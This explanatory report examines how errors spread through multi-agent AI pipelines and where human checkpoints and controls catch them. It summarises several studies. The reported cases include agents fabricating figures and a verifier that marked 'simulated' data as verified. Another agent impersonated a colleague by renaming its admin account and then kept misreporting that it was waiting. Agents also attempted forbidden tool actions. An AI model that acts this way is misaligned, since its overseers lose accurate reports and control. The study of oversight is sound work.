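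In the Who&When runs, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through, or around step 9 of a 50-step run. The failure became visible a median of two-thirds of the run later. In 71 of the 95 runs, the error first corrupted the system's information about its task, such as a plan, a list of facts or an interpretation of what a web page showed.

| How the error began | Runs | A heat-pump equivalent |
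|---|---|---|
| A wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 | The orchestrator has the current subsidy rules but bases the forecast on an expired scheme |
| A fabrication | 25 | The researcher states a market share that it never looked up |
| An observation misread or dropped | 10 | Installed units become annual sales |
| Faulty coordination, such as a bad handoff | 8 | The analyst receives a garbled version of its task |
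| A tool or interface fault | 7 | The spreadsheet tool fails to save a change |
| A defective brief | 4 | The manager names the wrong product range |
| A fault in an outside system | 1 | A statistics website returns the wrong page |

Misread observations, like the one in the Polish report, took the most steps to surface. In the Who&When runs, they took a median of 8.5 steps, compared with 5 for fabrications, though there were only ten misreadings. They typically passed from one agent's notes into a message, and then into another agent's action.

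Fabrication started 39% of the failures in CaptainAgent but only 7% of those in Magentic-One, the other main system. In ten CaptainAgent runs, the manager agent gave its group of experts a garbled version of the task or a different task, so they worked on the wrong question from the beginning. Anyone who compared the original prompt with that handoff could have seen the problem before the experts started.

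### Evidence that no agent used

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), an observation or message that contradicted the error appeared in the trace before the failure did. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but the agent never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but continued anyway. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

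Noticing a problem didn't help much either. An agent, tool or verifier flagged something wrong in 29 runs, and agents responded in 34, usually with a retry or a new plan. No response fully removed the error, though four removed part of it. Magentic-One's orchestrator, for example, uses a ledger to detect when the team is stuck in a loop. After it detected one, the new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the loop, and the loop returned in a different form.

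That result comes only from runs that failed. If a response had removed the error, the run might have succeeded and never been included. Annotators were also asked to label an error whose consequences lasted until the failure, which excludes errors that agents fully repaired. Even so, in most of the 11 runs where Claude's starting point came after the human label, the labelled step was a real mistake that the agents later fixed. The study therefore can't show how often agents recover from errors, but it does show that someone reading the trace with the right question in mind could have detected most of these failures.

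Wang and colleagues also describe an error that took an odd path, in a run from outside their sample. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Two observations showed what had happened, but the agent never used them. It never copied the code or changed the account name back.

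### What a failure label leaves out

Researchers often classify such failures with the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a list of 14 failure modes that Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in 2025. The three groups of modes cover the system's specification, misalignment between agents, and verification. Wang and colleagues applied MAST to the same runs, giving each run 2.9 labels on average. The table lists the ten modes that appeared in at least five runs.

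| Group | Failure mode | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Disobeying the task specification | 49 |
| Specification | Disobeying the role specification | 7 |
| Specification | Repeating steps | 33 |
| Specification | Not knowing when to stop | 5 |
| Misalignment between agents | Failing to ask for clarification | 12 |
| Misalignment between agents | Drifting away from the task | 15 |
| Misalignment between agents | Acting against one's own stated reasoning | 43 |
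| Verification | Stopping too early | 22 |
| Verification | Missing or incomplete verification | 44 |
| Verification | Incorrect verification | 44 |

The other four modes are losing the conversation history, restarting the conversation, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input.

These labels describe the surface failure, and one label can cover quite different causes. The 44 runs with incorrect verification began with 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, six bad handoffs, four misread observations and two defective briefs. In the heat-pump run, the incorrect verification label would fit the agent that compared the report with the spreadsheet and found no problem. Telling that agent to compare the figures more carefully would not help, because the figures agree, and it would have to open the web page to find the error.

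In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in the whole Who&When collection, the model provider's content filter crashed the orchestrator. In 25 of those 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written, so a person who receives a finished-looking answer can't assume that the run finished normally. Wang and colleagues found these cases with a simple text search, so the result doesn't depend on Claude's annotation. The human labels blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25, which suggests how hard it can be to identify the agent at fault.

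### Which controls would have reached the errors

For each run, Claude also judged which kinds of control could have detected the error and reached the part of the system the error had corrupted, and marked one of these controls as the most direct.

| Control | Runs it could have reached | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 70 (74%) | 11 |
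| A task contract that fixes goal and scope at the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| Rules for stalled runs and for stopping | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Provenance, a recorded source for each stored fact | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |
| Rules enforced while the system runs | 30 (32%) | 3 |
| Tests | 20 (21%) | 8 |

Independent judges have the widest reach, though a reviewer agent might not actually use the evidence. Provenance is most often the direct remedy, mainly because an agent that must attach a source to every fact can't store a fact it made up. It would do less for the Polish error, because the 500,000 figure does appear in a genuine source. To catch that error, the rule would have to require the original wording ("installed in homes") as well as the link, or require somebody to follow the link.

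Claude judged that people could have reached only a third of the failures and were never the most direct control, which is a little discouraging for human oversight. But these systems had no people in them, so Claude was guessing about a hypothetical reviewer whose expertise and position in the run were unspecified.

Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the brief or a stopping rule, so the restored run would have repeated it. In the other four, the error had already spread to state that the agents shared, which restoring one agent doesn't correct. Even in the 35 runs, something else would have to detect the error and find where it began, because a snapshot can't do either. In the heat-pump run, going back to just before the researcher read the page may lead to a correct reading the second time,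 but if the problem is the orchestrator's decision to assume a distributor, the run has to go back further and somebody has to change the plan.

These figures are all judgements about what a control would have reached. Wang and colleagues didn't rerun any system with a control added, so nobody knows how many of the 70 failures an independent judge would have prevented. The tasks were questions and programming jobs in sandboxes, and no run changed a shared or outside system, so the sample doesn't include the kind of damage a pipeline can do by emailing a distributor. Both collections date from 2025, and newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, or different ones.

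### How one agent's claim becomes another's premise

In the 95 traces, errors travelled between agents, but each run had its own error, so the runs are hard to compare. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead follows a single false claim through six popular frameworks.

They count an agent as having adopted the claim if its output states or implies the claim, or if its conclusion would not hold without the claim. The last condition matters for a forecast because the spreadsheet's revenue figure depends on 500,000 annual sales whether or not the words "annual sales" appear beside it.

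Their model gives each agent i a probability sᵢ(t) of holding the false claim at round t, and updates it like this:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) · sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) · fᵢ(t)

fᵢ(t) = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β · sⱼ(t))

The product runs over every agent j whose output agent i reads. β is the chance that an agent adopts the claim from reading one agent that holds it. δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round, by correcting itself or checking a source. If β is 0.5, an agent that reads one colleague with the false claim has a 50% chance of adopting it. The chance rises to 75% with two such colleagues and 87.5% with three. The formula treats each colleague as a separate chance to pass on the claim, even if all three copied it from the same page. This seems to describe the danger fairly, since three agents repeating 500,000 can look like three sources.

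Xie and colleagues also derive a condition under which a small error grows, β · ρ(A) > δ. Here β is the rate at which one agent passes the error to another, and δ is the rate at which agents drop it. A is the table of who reads whom, and ρ(A), its spectral radius, measures how strongly those links feed back into each other. For five agents who all read each other, ρ(A) is 4, so the error grows unless agents drop it at least four times as fast as one colleague passes it on. The condition is of little use for a one-way chain, which describes most of the heat-pump run. In such a chain ρ(A) is 0, so the condition predicts no growth, but an error can still pass from each agent to the next. In Xie and colleagues' test with a five-agent chain, it reached 92% of the agents on average.

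The experiment used to fit the model had a random codeword as the "claim". Agents hardly ever dropped the codeword (the fitted δ was between 0 and 0.025), but they had no reason to object to something meaningless, so this doesn't show how readily they would correct a false fact.

In the more realistic tracer experiment, Xie and colleagues planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source migration in teams of three or four agents, and counted the agents that relied on it. Every agent ended up relying on the notice in MetaGPT, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and CAMEL, as did 89.2% on average in LangChain. Some of the fully affected teams included a reviewer or quality-assurance role, so naming an agent a reviewer did not stop the spread.

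This is a hard test, though, because the notice was in the standing instructions of the agent where the work began, and models tend to follow such instructions. In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues sent a plain false claim as an ordinary message and looked at the final product. In most settings, the claim affected almost none of the products. In the worst case, MetaGPT on multi-step logic and calculation problems, it affected 46.7% of them. How a claim arrives evidently matters a great deal. The Polish sales figure falls somewhere between these cases, because it isn't an instruction but comes from the agent whose job is to supply it, in the handoff that the analyst has to work from.

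How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In the two frameworks with a central agent, a false claim planted there reached every agent. When it started with one of the workers, the rate fell to 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph, because the claim could spread only if the central agent took it up. An orchestrator can therefore contain a specialist's error, but its own errors can reach the whole team. If the assumption that "enter" means using a distributor is wrong, the error is the orchestrator's. The sales figure is a specialist's error, but it can ruin the report even if it reaches only the analyst.

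Xie and colleagues also argue that late corrections are harder, and measure this by counting the rounds of work that already contain the error when somebody steps in. The count rises from 1.0 at the second step to 3.9 at the sixth, which is expected because more work has accumulated by then. It measures how much a correction has to deal with, but not how likely the correction is to succeed.

### Predicting the spread from each agent's behaviour

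The adoption model gives every agent in a team the same β and δ, but an analyst that recalculates market totals will stop errors that an editor lets through. Yu, Lu and colleagues developed REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents) in their experiments with deliberate errors. This method measures each agent separately and then joins the measurements along the workflow.

Each measurement needs a pair of runs on the same question, one of them with an inserted error. A separate model compares the two runs and scores the difference in each agent's input and output from 0 to 1. It does this for four types of problem: factual errors, hallucinations (invented content), unfaithfulness to sources, and irrelevance to the task. REPA then fits two sets of weights for each agent v:

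input difference = Aᵥ × (differences in everything the agent reads)

output difference = Mᵥ × input difference

Aᵥ describes how much of the upstream error reaches the agent, and Mᵥ describes what the agent does with it. The weights can also link different types of problem, so a factual error in the input can become an unsupported claim in the output. To predict the effect on the final answer, REPA starts with the measured error at its source, applies each agent's weights in turn, and adds up the contributions where paths meet.

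To illustrate with invented weights, suppose the Polish report has a single type of error, which the analyst multiplies by 0.9 and the editor by 0.8. The text then receives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the researcher's original error. An analyst that compared the market size with the distributor's share might have a weight of 0.2, and then only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 of the error would reach the text. The manager could use such figures to decide which handoff to read.

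On new questions, REPA was good at ranking conditions by how strongly an error affected the output. The rank correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.83 to 0.85 for the three models, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A regression from the initial error to the final output that ignored the agents in between had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.58. REPA was less good at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale, only slightly better than the regression's 0.25 to 0.26.

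REPA also helped with repairs. Yu, Lu and colleagues disabled one agent's role in a workflow, which lowered accuracy to about 17%, and then let the system restore one agent's original prompt. When REPA chose the agent, accuracy recovered to about 31%, close to the intact workflow's 32%. Choosing the agent whose output had changed most worked less well, because that agent may be passing on another agent's error.

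REPA's scores measure how much the content changes when an error is introduced, not the probability that the report will be wrong, and a large change in wording may leave the conclusion intact. The experiments used question answering with fairly small open models, and the rank correlation varied from 0.50 to 0.93 across ten subject areas. To obtain the weights, a company would also have to run its own pipeline many times with deliberate errors, and Yu, Lu and colleagues suggest about 100 measurements. That is practical for a fixed team of agents but much less so for a pipeline that creates new specialists for every prompt.

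### When errors shrink

Passing work from agent to agent can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had two or three models answer the same question in turn, with each model seeing all earlier answers. They ran 500 chains on ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. They split each answer into claims and scored the answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning the claims were less well supported, using both reference facts and a language model as judge.

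In chains of three, this hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Jamshidi and colleagues tracked individual claims from one answer to the next. They found that the later model corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4%, passed on 21.3% with the error intact, made 7.3% worse and deleted 11.4%. In 3.8% of cases, it distorted or dropped a claim that had been true.

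Those deletions and distortions help explain why factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. A model that rewrites cautiously makes fewer unsupported statements but also loses some true ones. A single agent that could look up documents had a worse hallucination score than the three-model chain (0.352) but better accuracy (0.815). In the heat-pump report, an editor could lower the hallucination score by removing the market size, but the manager would then lack the number she most needs.

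Part of the improvement comes from which model answered at each position. The averages for each position match the averages for each model, which means the main experiment always used the same order. In the chains of three, GPT-5.3, which had the worst (highest) score, went first, and Llama-3-70B, which had the best, went last. A further comparison of six orders helps to separate the effect of the model from the effect of seeing earlier answers. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338, about a fifth lower than the 0.418 that GPT-5.3 averaged when it answered first, so seeing earlier answers appears to help.

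The results probably differ from those of the tracer experiment because the work is different. In these chains, every model does the same job, has the original question, and has some background knowledge of photosynthesis or the Roman Empire, so a later model can contradict an earlier one. In a pipeline with specialists, the analyst has a different job from the researcher, doesn't receive the web pages, and has little independent knowledge of last year's heat-pump sales in Poland. It can correct the figure only if something else in the handoff contradicts it or if it looks the figure up. Errors are more likely to shrink when a later agent has both the original material and a reason to redo the work, which takes up some of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

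### What the factors 17.2 and 4.4 measure

In their comparison of single agents and teams, Kim and colleagues also report "error amplification" factors of 17.2 for agents that work independently and 4.4 for agents under an orchestrator. The first figure cannot mean that an independent team is 17 times as likely to fail as a single agent, because the single agents already failed 53.4% of the tasks on average.

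The factors estimate how much extra computation results from coordination failures between agents. Kim and colleagues derive them from the tokens, or small units of text, in the traces. The factor is 1.0 for a single agent, 7.8 for agents that debate each other, and 5.1 for a mixture of debate and an orchestrator. The 95% confidence intervals are 14.3 to 20.1 for independent agents and 3.8 to 5.0 for agents with an orchestrator. The study uses one value for each arrangement across all six benchmarks, so the factors don't show how badly an error would spread in a particular kind of job.

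Kim and colleagues measure actual failures with a different ratio, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which they put at about 1.1 to 1.3. Calculated from their average success rates, the ratio is 1.18 for independent agents, which failed 63.0% of tasks, and 1.01 for teams with an orchestrator, which failed 53.7%. In their statistical model of performance, the amplification factor had no significant effect on its own (p = 0.658). Overhead and inefficiency better explained the differences between arrangements.

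Their count of error types is more useful to somebody overseeing a pipeline. In 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, single agents left out necessary information that had already come up. An orchestrator reduced this to 8.3%. Accumulated calculation errors fell less, from a range of 20.9% to 24.1% with single agents to 18.3% with an orchestrator. Independent agents improved little on either type of error. An orchestrator that collects every agent's findings is well placed to notice a missing one. In the heat-pump report, nothing is missing and the 500,000 is the same in the notes, the spreadsheet and the text, so an orchestrator would find no gap or mismatch.

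## Where human checkpoints can sit

No agent in the Polish run had a reason to question the 500,000 figure. A manager who sells heat pumps might find it odd at a glance, but only if the run stops and shows it to her. A checkpoint, where the run waits for a person's decision, can sit anywhere between the prompt and the delivery. An early checkpoint catches errors while little depends on them, but gives the person less to look at.

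### Seven positions in the heat-pump run

| Position | What the manager sees | What she can still change cheaply | Errors she can spot | Errors she misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief and acceptance criteria | Her prompt and the system's questions | Everything | An unclear goal, such as distributor or factory | Anything the agents do later |
| Plan approval | The subtasks, their order and the stated assumptions | The scope and the division of work | A wrong assumption, or no subtask for installer training | Wrong facts that no agent has looked up yet |
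| Hires and permissions | Each agent's role, tools and access | Who does the work and what they can open | A market researcher with access to the finance folder | Poor work by a suitable agent |
| Handoffs | The findings that one agent passes to another | A page of notes, before other agents build on it | A misread figure, if the source text is attached | Sources that the researcher set aside |
| Irreversible or outward-facing actions | The exact email, payment or upload | The action, until it happens | A wrong recipient or a confidential number | Whether the work behind the action is sound |
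| Spending and time limits | Cost, elapsed time and progress | Whether to continue | Loops and runaway hiring | Mistakes that are quick and cheap to make |
| Release | The finished report and spreadsheet | Wording, and whether anyone acts on the report | Gaps, contradictions and unmet criteria | Errors that agree in both files |

Questions about the brief take the least effort to answer, but the answers lose value quickly as the run proceeds. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this decline on 84 tasks that each lacked some information the agent needed. They supplied the missing information at a set point in the run and stopped the agent from asking for it, so only the timing varied. The scores below come from a benchmark of tool use and give the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

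| Missing information | Given in the prompt | At 10% of the run | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (what to deliver) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input (which data to use) | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Whether "enter" means a distributor or a factory is a question about the goal, so the manager needs to answer it before the research starts. She can name the right cost file a little later. Gulati and colleagues' conclusion that any clarification after the midpoint does worse than none seems too strong, because only late input information clearly did harm. Late goal information made almost no difference, and on a code-repair benchmark, supplying a missing rule or limit still helped 90% of the way through (0.68 against 0.56). The averages for the tool-use benchmark also rest on only 5 to 28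 combinations of task and model.

The brief is also the best place to set acceptance criteria, because the manager hasn't yet seen a polished report that might lead her to relax them. She could require a source and a year for every market figure, and a forecast for the case where the company stays out of Poland.

Plan approval works best when the orchestrator writes its assumptions down. The subtask "profile five distributors" implies that the company will sell through a distributor, but a reviewer could easily miss that. The assumption is much easier to reject when the plan states it: "Assumes sales through a distributor; a factory would need a different forecast."

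People can set limits before a run instead of approving each new agent, which would be tedious when an orchestrator can create agents in seconds. Luo and Leon-Garcia propose limits on which kinds of subagent the system may create, how many, how many levels deep, and with what access. In a sample specification for their prototype, one agent may create at most three subagents, and a researcher agent must give a reason and get a person's approval before it can use a new web tool. Fixed-rule software checks every change the orchestrator proposes, so the orchestrator can't widen its own authority. In 75 test runs where agents could see tools they had no permission to use, they attempted 187 forbidden actions, and none took effect. A script approved everything that reached a human checkpoint, so the test didn't measure human judgement.

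A pipeline usually has too many handoffs between agents for anyone to read them all. The handoffs worth reading are those that much of the later work depends on, such as the page a market researcher agent passes to an analyst agent. If that page shows the source's original wording beside each number, a manager could spot a misread sales figure in seconds.

For outward-facing actions, Luo and Leon-Garcia put the checkpoint in software between the agents and their tools. The software can allow an action, block it, alter it (for instance, by deleting a confidential figure) or hold it for a person to review. Checking one action at a time can miss a harmful sequence. An agent may have good reason to read the company's unit costs and to email a distributor, but if it reads the costs just before writing the email, it could leak them. The manager should therefore see what the agent read as well as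 what it wrote.

A spending or time limit catches an agent stuck in a loop, but not one that misreads a web page, because misreading takes no more money or time than reading correctly. At release, the manager can easily withhold the report, but correcting it may mean redoing the forecast and most of the text. She also may not recognise a bad report by then.

### What sets off a review

Luo and Leon-Garcia distinguish three triggers for a review: a rule fixed in advance, a request by an agent, and an alarm raised by the orchestrator. A fixed rule might stop the run before any email leaves the company. It doesn't depend on the agents' confidence, but it covers only situations that somebody foresaw.

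An agent can also ask for help when it is uncertain or doesn't understand what the user wants. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's design, the request goes to the orchestrator, which decides whether a person needs to see it. The orchestrator can also start a review itself when it detects a pattern across the whole run, such as rising costs or unusual behaviour.

In the heat-pump run, the researcher agent detects no uncertainty in its figure of 500,000, so it doesn't send the manager a question, and the orchestrator detects nothing unusual. The manager would see the figure only if a fixed rule required it, such as "before the forecast starts, show me each market figure with the sentence it came from".

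Agents also tend to ask too late. In another 300 sessions, Gulati and colleagues gave three models a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. By the time the first two asked, an answer about the goal had lost most of its value. All three models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

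When a review happens only if the agent is unsure, the reviewer never sees the errors the agent makes confidently. Better timing or a more skilled reviewer wouldn't solve this problem.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, provide some numbers. READY is their method for working out how much human review an AI system needs to reach a given reliability. They tested it with 16 systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system chose one of four verdicts and stated its confidence as a percentage. Verdicts below a confidence threshold went to a reviewer, and the reliability of the whole arrangement was

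reliability = u·a + (1 − u)·h

where u is the share of verdicts accepted without review, a is their accuracy, and h is the reviewer's success rate. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that h was 90%; no clinician actually reviewed the cases. They chose each threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability was at least 76%.

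On their own, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify, GPT-5.4 needed review on 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. It was more confident in a randomly chosen correct verdict than in a randomly chosen incorrect one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% by chance.

The gap of nearly ten points is less precise than it looks because systems state only a limited number of confidence levels, so the threshold moves in jumps and can overshoot the target. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 had identical accuracy, and Qwen's confidence was more reliable, yet Qwen needed 61.9% review, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax. Still, a company can't tell from accuracy alone how much review it will need.

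Some wrong verdicts still skip review because the model is confident in them. The reported reliability implies that about 16% of Sonnet 5's unreviewed verdicts and about 22% of GPT-5.4's were wrong. The Gemini models stated 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases, so no confidence threshold can separate good verdicts from bad among those cases. Gemini-3.1-Pro was wrong about a quarter of the time even on the half of its verdicts it was most confident in, and it qualified only by sending every case to review. A company could add a fixed rule that sends a random sample of confident results to a person, which would at least show how often they are wrong.

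### When a checkpoint pays

Suppose that a plan contains a serious error with probability q, and that a reviewer catches it with probability d. Early repair takes r hours, late repair takes R hours, and the review itself takes c hours. Without the checkpoint, the expected cost is q·R. With it, the expected cost is c + q·[d·r + (1 − d)·R], because any error the reviewer misses still needs late repair. The checkpoint therefore pays when

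q·d·(R − r) > c

For the heat-pump plan, let q = 0.2, d = 0.6, R = 10 hours, r = 1 hour and c = 0.5 hours (all invented). The left side is 0.2 × 0.6 × 9 = 1.08 hours, and approval takes 0.5 hours, so it saves about 35 minutes per run on average. The manager catches an error in only 12% of runs, but each catch avoids nine hours of extra repair. With the other values unchanged, approval still saves time on average if she catches as few as 28% of errors, or if only one plan in ten has an error.

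The rule assumes that somebody eventually finds and repairs the error. If nobody does, R is the loss from acting on a bad report, and entering the wrong market would do far more harm than losing ten hours. The rule also treats an hour of the manager's time as equal to an hour of computer time, which is usually much cheaper. It leaves out waiting time, but a half-hour review can hold up a run overnight if the request arrives after she has gone home. Finally, it keeps d constant, although approval fatigue is likely to lower it as requests accumulate.

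More checkpoints don't necessarily help. After the first approval, the chance that the plan still contains the error is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. A second review that also catches 60% of errors would save an average of 0.08 × 0.6 × 9 = 0.43 hours, which is less time than the review takes. This estimate is optimistic, because the same person is likely to miss the same error twice.

A different check can be worthwhile if it is quick. If the market research has a 2% chance of error, as in the earlier example of 20 subtasks, checking its figures saves 0.02 × 0.6 × 9 = 0.11 hours on average, or about six minutes. That justifies spending two minutes comparing the figures with their source sentences, but not half an hour reading the research.

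### What people do with a plan

The cost rule also assumes that a reviewer never makes a good plan worse, which isn't always true. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. Some could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Three of the six tasks came with a flawed plan.

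In one experiment, involving people helped to repair flawed plans and execution mistakes, but in some tasks it made the plan worse. It did not make people's trust more accurate, apparently because bad plans looked plausible. It also added mental effort and left people less confident in their decisions. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old, so we can't tell from this experiment how often today's plans need repair. Bad plans may well still be hard to spot, since newer models write more convincingly.

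A small share of spoiled plans is enough to cancel the benefit of approval. If the manager spoils 5% of sound plans, and each takes ten hours to fix, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes. The average saving then falls from 35 minutes to about 11.

*SPOQ* (Carbowitz and Kumar, 2026) reports a much better result for human review in software. The system it describes, also called SPOQ, coordinates coding agents by planning a project, scoring the plan and then dividing the work. On four benchmark projects, when a person reviewed and refined the plan, defects fell from 0.47 to 0.03 per task and the share of tests passed rose from 96.5% to 99.75%. These runs also had 2.5 rounds of rework instead of one, so the plan review may not account for all of the improvement.

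In a separate experiment on the same four projects, Carbowitz and Kumar found 0.34 defects per task with no validation, fewer than the 0.47 from the fully automated system with its validation steps. If results vary that much between experiments, four projects are too few to show how much the person contributed. The developers of SPOQ also ran the tests themselves, which is another reason for caution. In a smaller comparison of plans written by an open model, human review raised the share of requirements covered from 88.75% to 95%, mostly by adding cases that the plan had left out, which is the kind of error plan approval ought to catch.

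*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 13 participants, all from one industry research lab, corrected faulty plans for a team of agents. They saw each plan as a diagram of subtasks. Ten preferred to inspect and clean up the plan before running it, while three ran it early and used the failures to guide their edits. Plans made with the basic tools were slightly better than those made with extra tools for revising selected parts of the plan or for merging and splitting subtasks. However, the merging and splitting tools took less mental effort than manual edits. Participants also checked results less carefully towards the end of their sessions.

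How the system applies a correction also affects whether the revised plan works. He, Kim and colleagues gave a planner broken plans and feedback on how to fix them. On maths problems, 84% of the revised plans gave the right answer when the planner rewrote the whole plan, but only 54.5% did when it rewrote just the selected part. The gap was widest when parallel steps had to be merged (76% against 2%) and almost as wide when a step was missing (86% against 13%). If the manager changes "distributor" to "factory", the orchestrator should probably rewrite the whole plan. The manager should then reread all of it, because full rewrites in the study occasionally changed parts that were fine.

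### How far apart to put the reviews

A manager who can afford several reviews also has to decide when to hold them. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, treat this as an optimisation problem. An agent builds a product in T stages, and a person reviews it at K of them, s₁ < s₂ < … < s_K. The person knows what each stage should contain, but the agent has to guess. The loss of a schedule S is

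J(S) = E[Σₜ (wₜ − Zₜ)²] + Σₖ c(sₖ)

wₜ is what the finished product contains for stage t, Zₜ is what the person wanted there, and E is the average over possible cases. The first sum measures how far the product is from what the person wanted. The second adds up the review costs, where c(sₖ) is the cost of a review at stage sₖ.

Luo and Ding assume that the agent's error depends only on the number of stages since the last review and grows with that number. In their model, each review reduces the error in the work done since the previous review to a fixed fraction, κ, of its original size. Later reviews take more effort because there is more to read.

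Under these assumptions, each gap between reviews in the best schedule is at least as long as the one before. If reviewing takes almost no effort, the gaps are nearly equal. As the effort of reading a longer draft rises, the reviews move towards the start, and if it rises steeply enough, all K of them belong in the first K stages. For example, suppose there are ten stages and three reviews, each of which removes 80% of the error (κ = 0.2). If the effort of reading one more stage counts as 0.4 times the error that an unsupervised stage adds, the best times to review are after stages 1, 4 and 9. If each review removes only 30% of the error and the reading effort counts as 1.3 times the error an unsupervised stage adds, the best times are after stages 1, 3 and 6.

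Luo and Ding tested five such schedules, and one with no reviews, on two jobs. An agent wrote the "related work" section for each of 40 research papers, and it built ten web pages. Quality scores run from 1 to 10.

| Reviews after stages | Quality of related work | Text read by the reviewer (tokens) | Quality of web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 |
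| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 | 819 | 7.74 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 | 1,122 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 |

For related work, the timing of the reviews made almost no difference to quality. The five scores are within 0.2 points of each other, and each has a standard error of 0.12 to 0.18. But three late reviews required 3.5 times as much reading as three early ones. For web pages, waiting until stage 7 led to lower quality than reviewing after stages 1, 3 and 6, but reviewing after stages 1, 3 and 6 wasn't clearly better than reviewing after stages 2, 5 and 8.

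The experiment is a weak test of the principle. Four of the five schedules have gaps that never shrink, including 2, 5 and 8, which Luo and Ding present as the uniform alternative. The "human" reviewers were language models that could compare the draft with the published section or the design document, whereas a real manager may not know what she wants until she sees a draft. The formula also gives every stage equal weight, although a wrong figure in the market research does more damage than a clumsy paragraph.

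### Running with no checkpoints in the middle

The alternative is to let the pipeline finish and review only the result. There is a good case for this. Agents work quickly, so a pause for approval can take longer than the work it interrupts. Reruns can be cheap, as OMC's $16 research survey suggests, and a bad draft does no harm if it hasn't left the system.

The cost rule partly supports this case. With the other values unchanged, approving the heat-pump plan is worthwhile only if late repair takes more than about 5.2 hours. If reading the report, noticing the wrong assumption and getting a corrected version would take an hour and a half of the manager's time, she should skip the approval.

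However, being able to rerun the pipeline easily helps only a user who knows she needs to. The distributor assumption may be obvious in the finished report, but the error in the sales figure isn't, because the same number appears in the text and the spreadsheet.

Reruns also tend to repeat errors that come from the brief. In the clarification experiment, at least one of three attempts succeeded 40% of the time when agents never received the missing goal information, compared with 78% when they received it a tenth of the way through. Even when one of three reports was good, a manager would still have to recognise which one.

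In both of Luo and Ding's tests, the runs without reviews scored lowest, by about one point for related work and two to three points for web pages. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the hands-off approach, because those runs also had no final review or rerun. The schedule with reviews after the first three stages is more informative, because the agent then worked through the last seven alone. It achieved about four-fifths of the best schedule's improvement for related work and just over half for web pages.

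For the heat-pump report, the manager could reasonably settle the brief, approve the plan and then leave the agents alone until release, except to check the market figures when they are handed off. That check is worth interrupting the run for because it takes two minutes and later steps are unlikely to expose a mistake in the figures. This arrangement works only if the software holds any outgoing email for her approval.

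## What human reviewers notice when asked to approve

The 60% chance that the heat-pump manager would catch a serious error in the plan was only a figure to illustrate the rule for deciding when a checkpoint is worthwhile. A large measurement now exists for approval prompts, which ask a person to allow one specific action, and the catch rate is far lower.

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced most approval prompts in Claude Code with an automated check. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why. Users had been approving 97% of the prompts, but they rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude presented for approval.

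Many users had already arranged to see fewer approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. The rule covered every shell command for 5% of users and an interpreter such as Python for another 43%. Allowing an interpreter is nearly as broad, because a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off.

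### A dangerous command among routine ones

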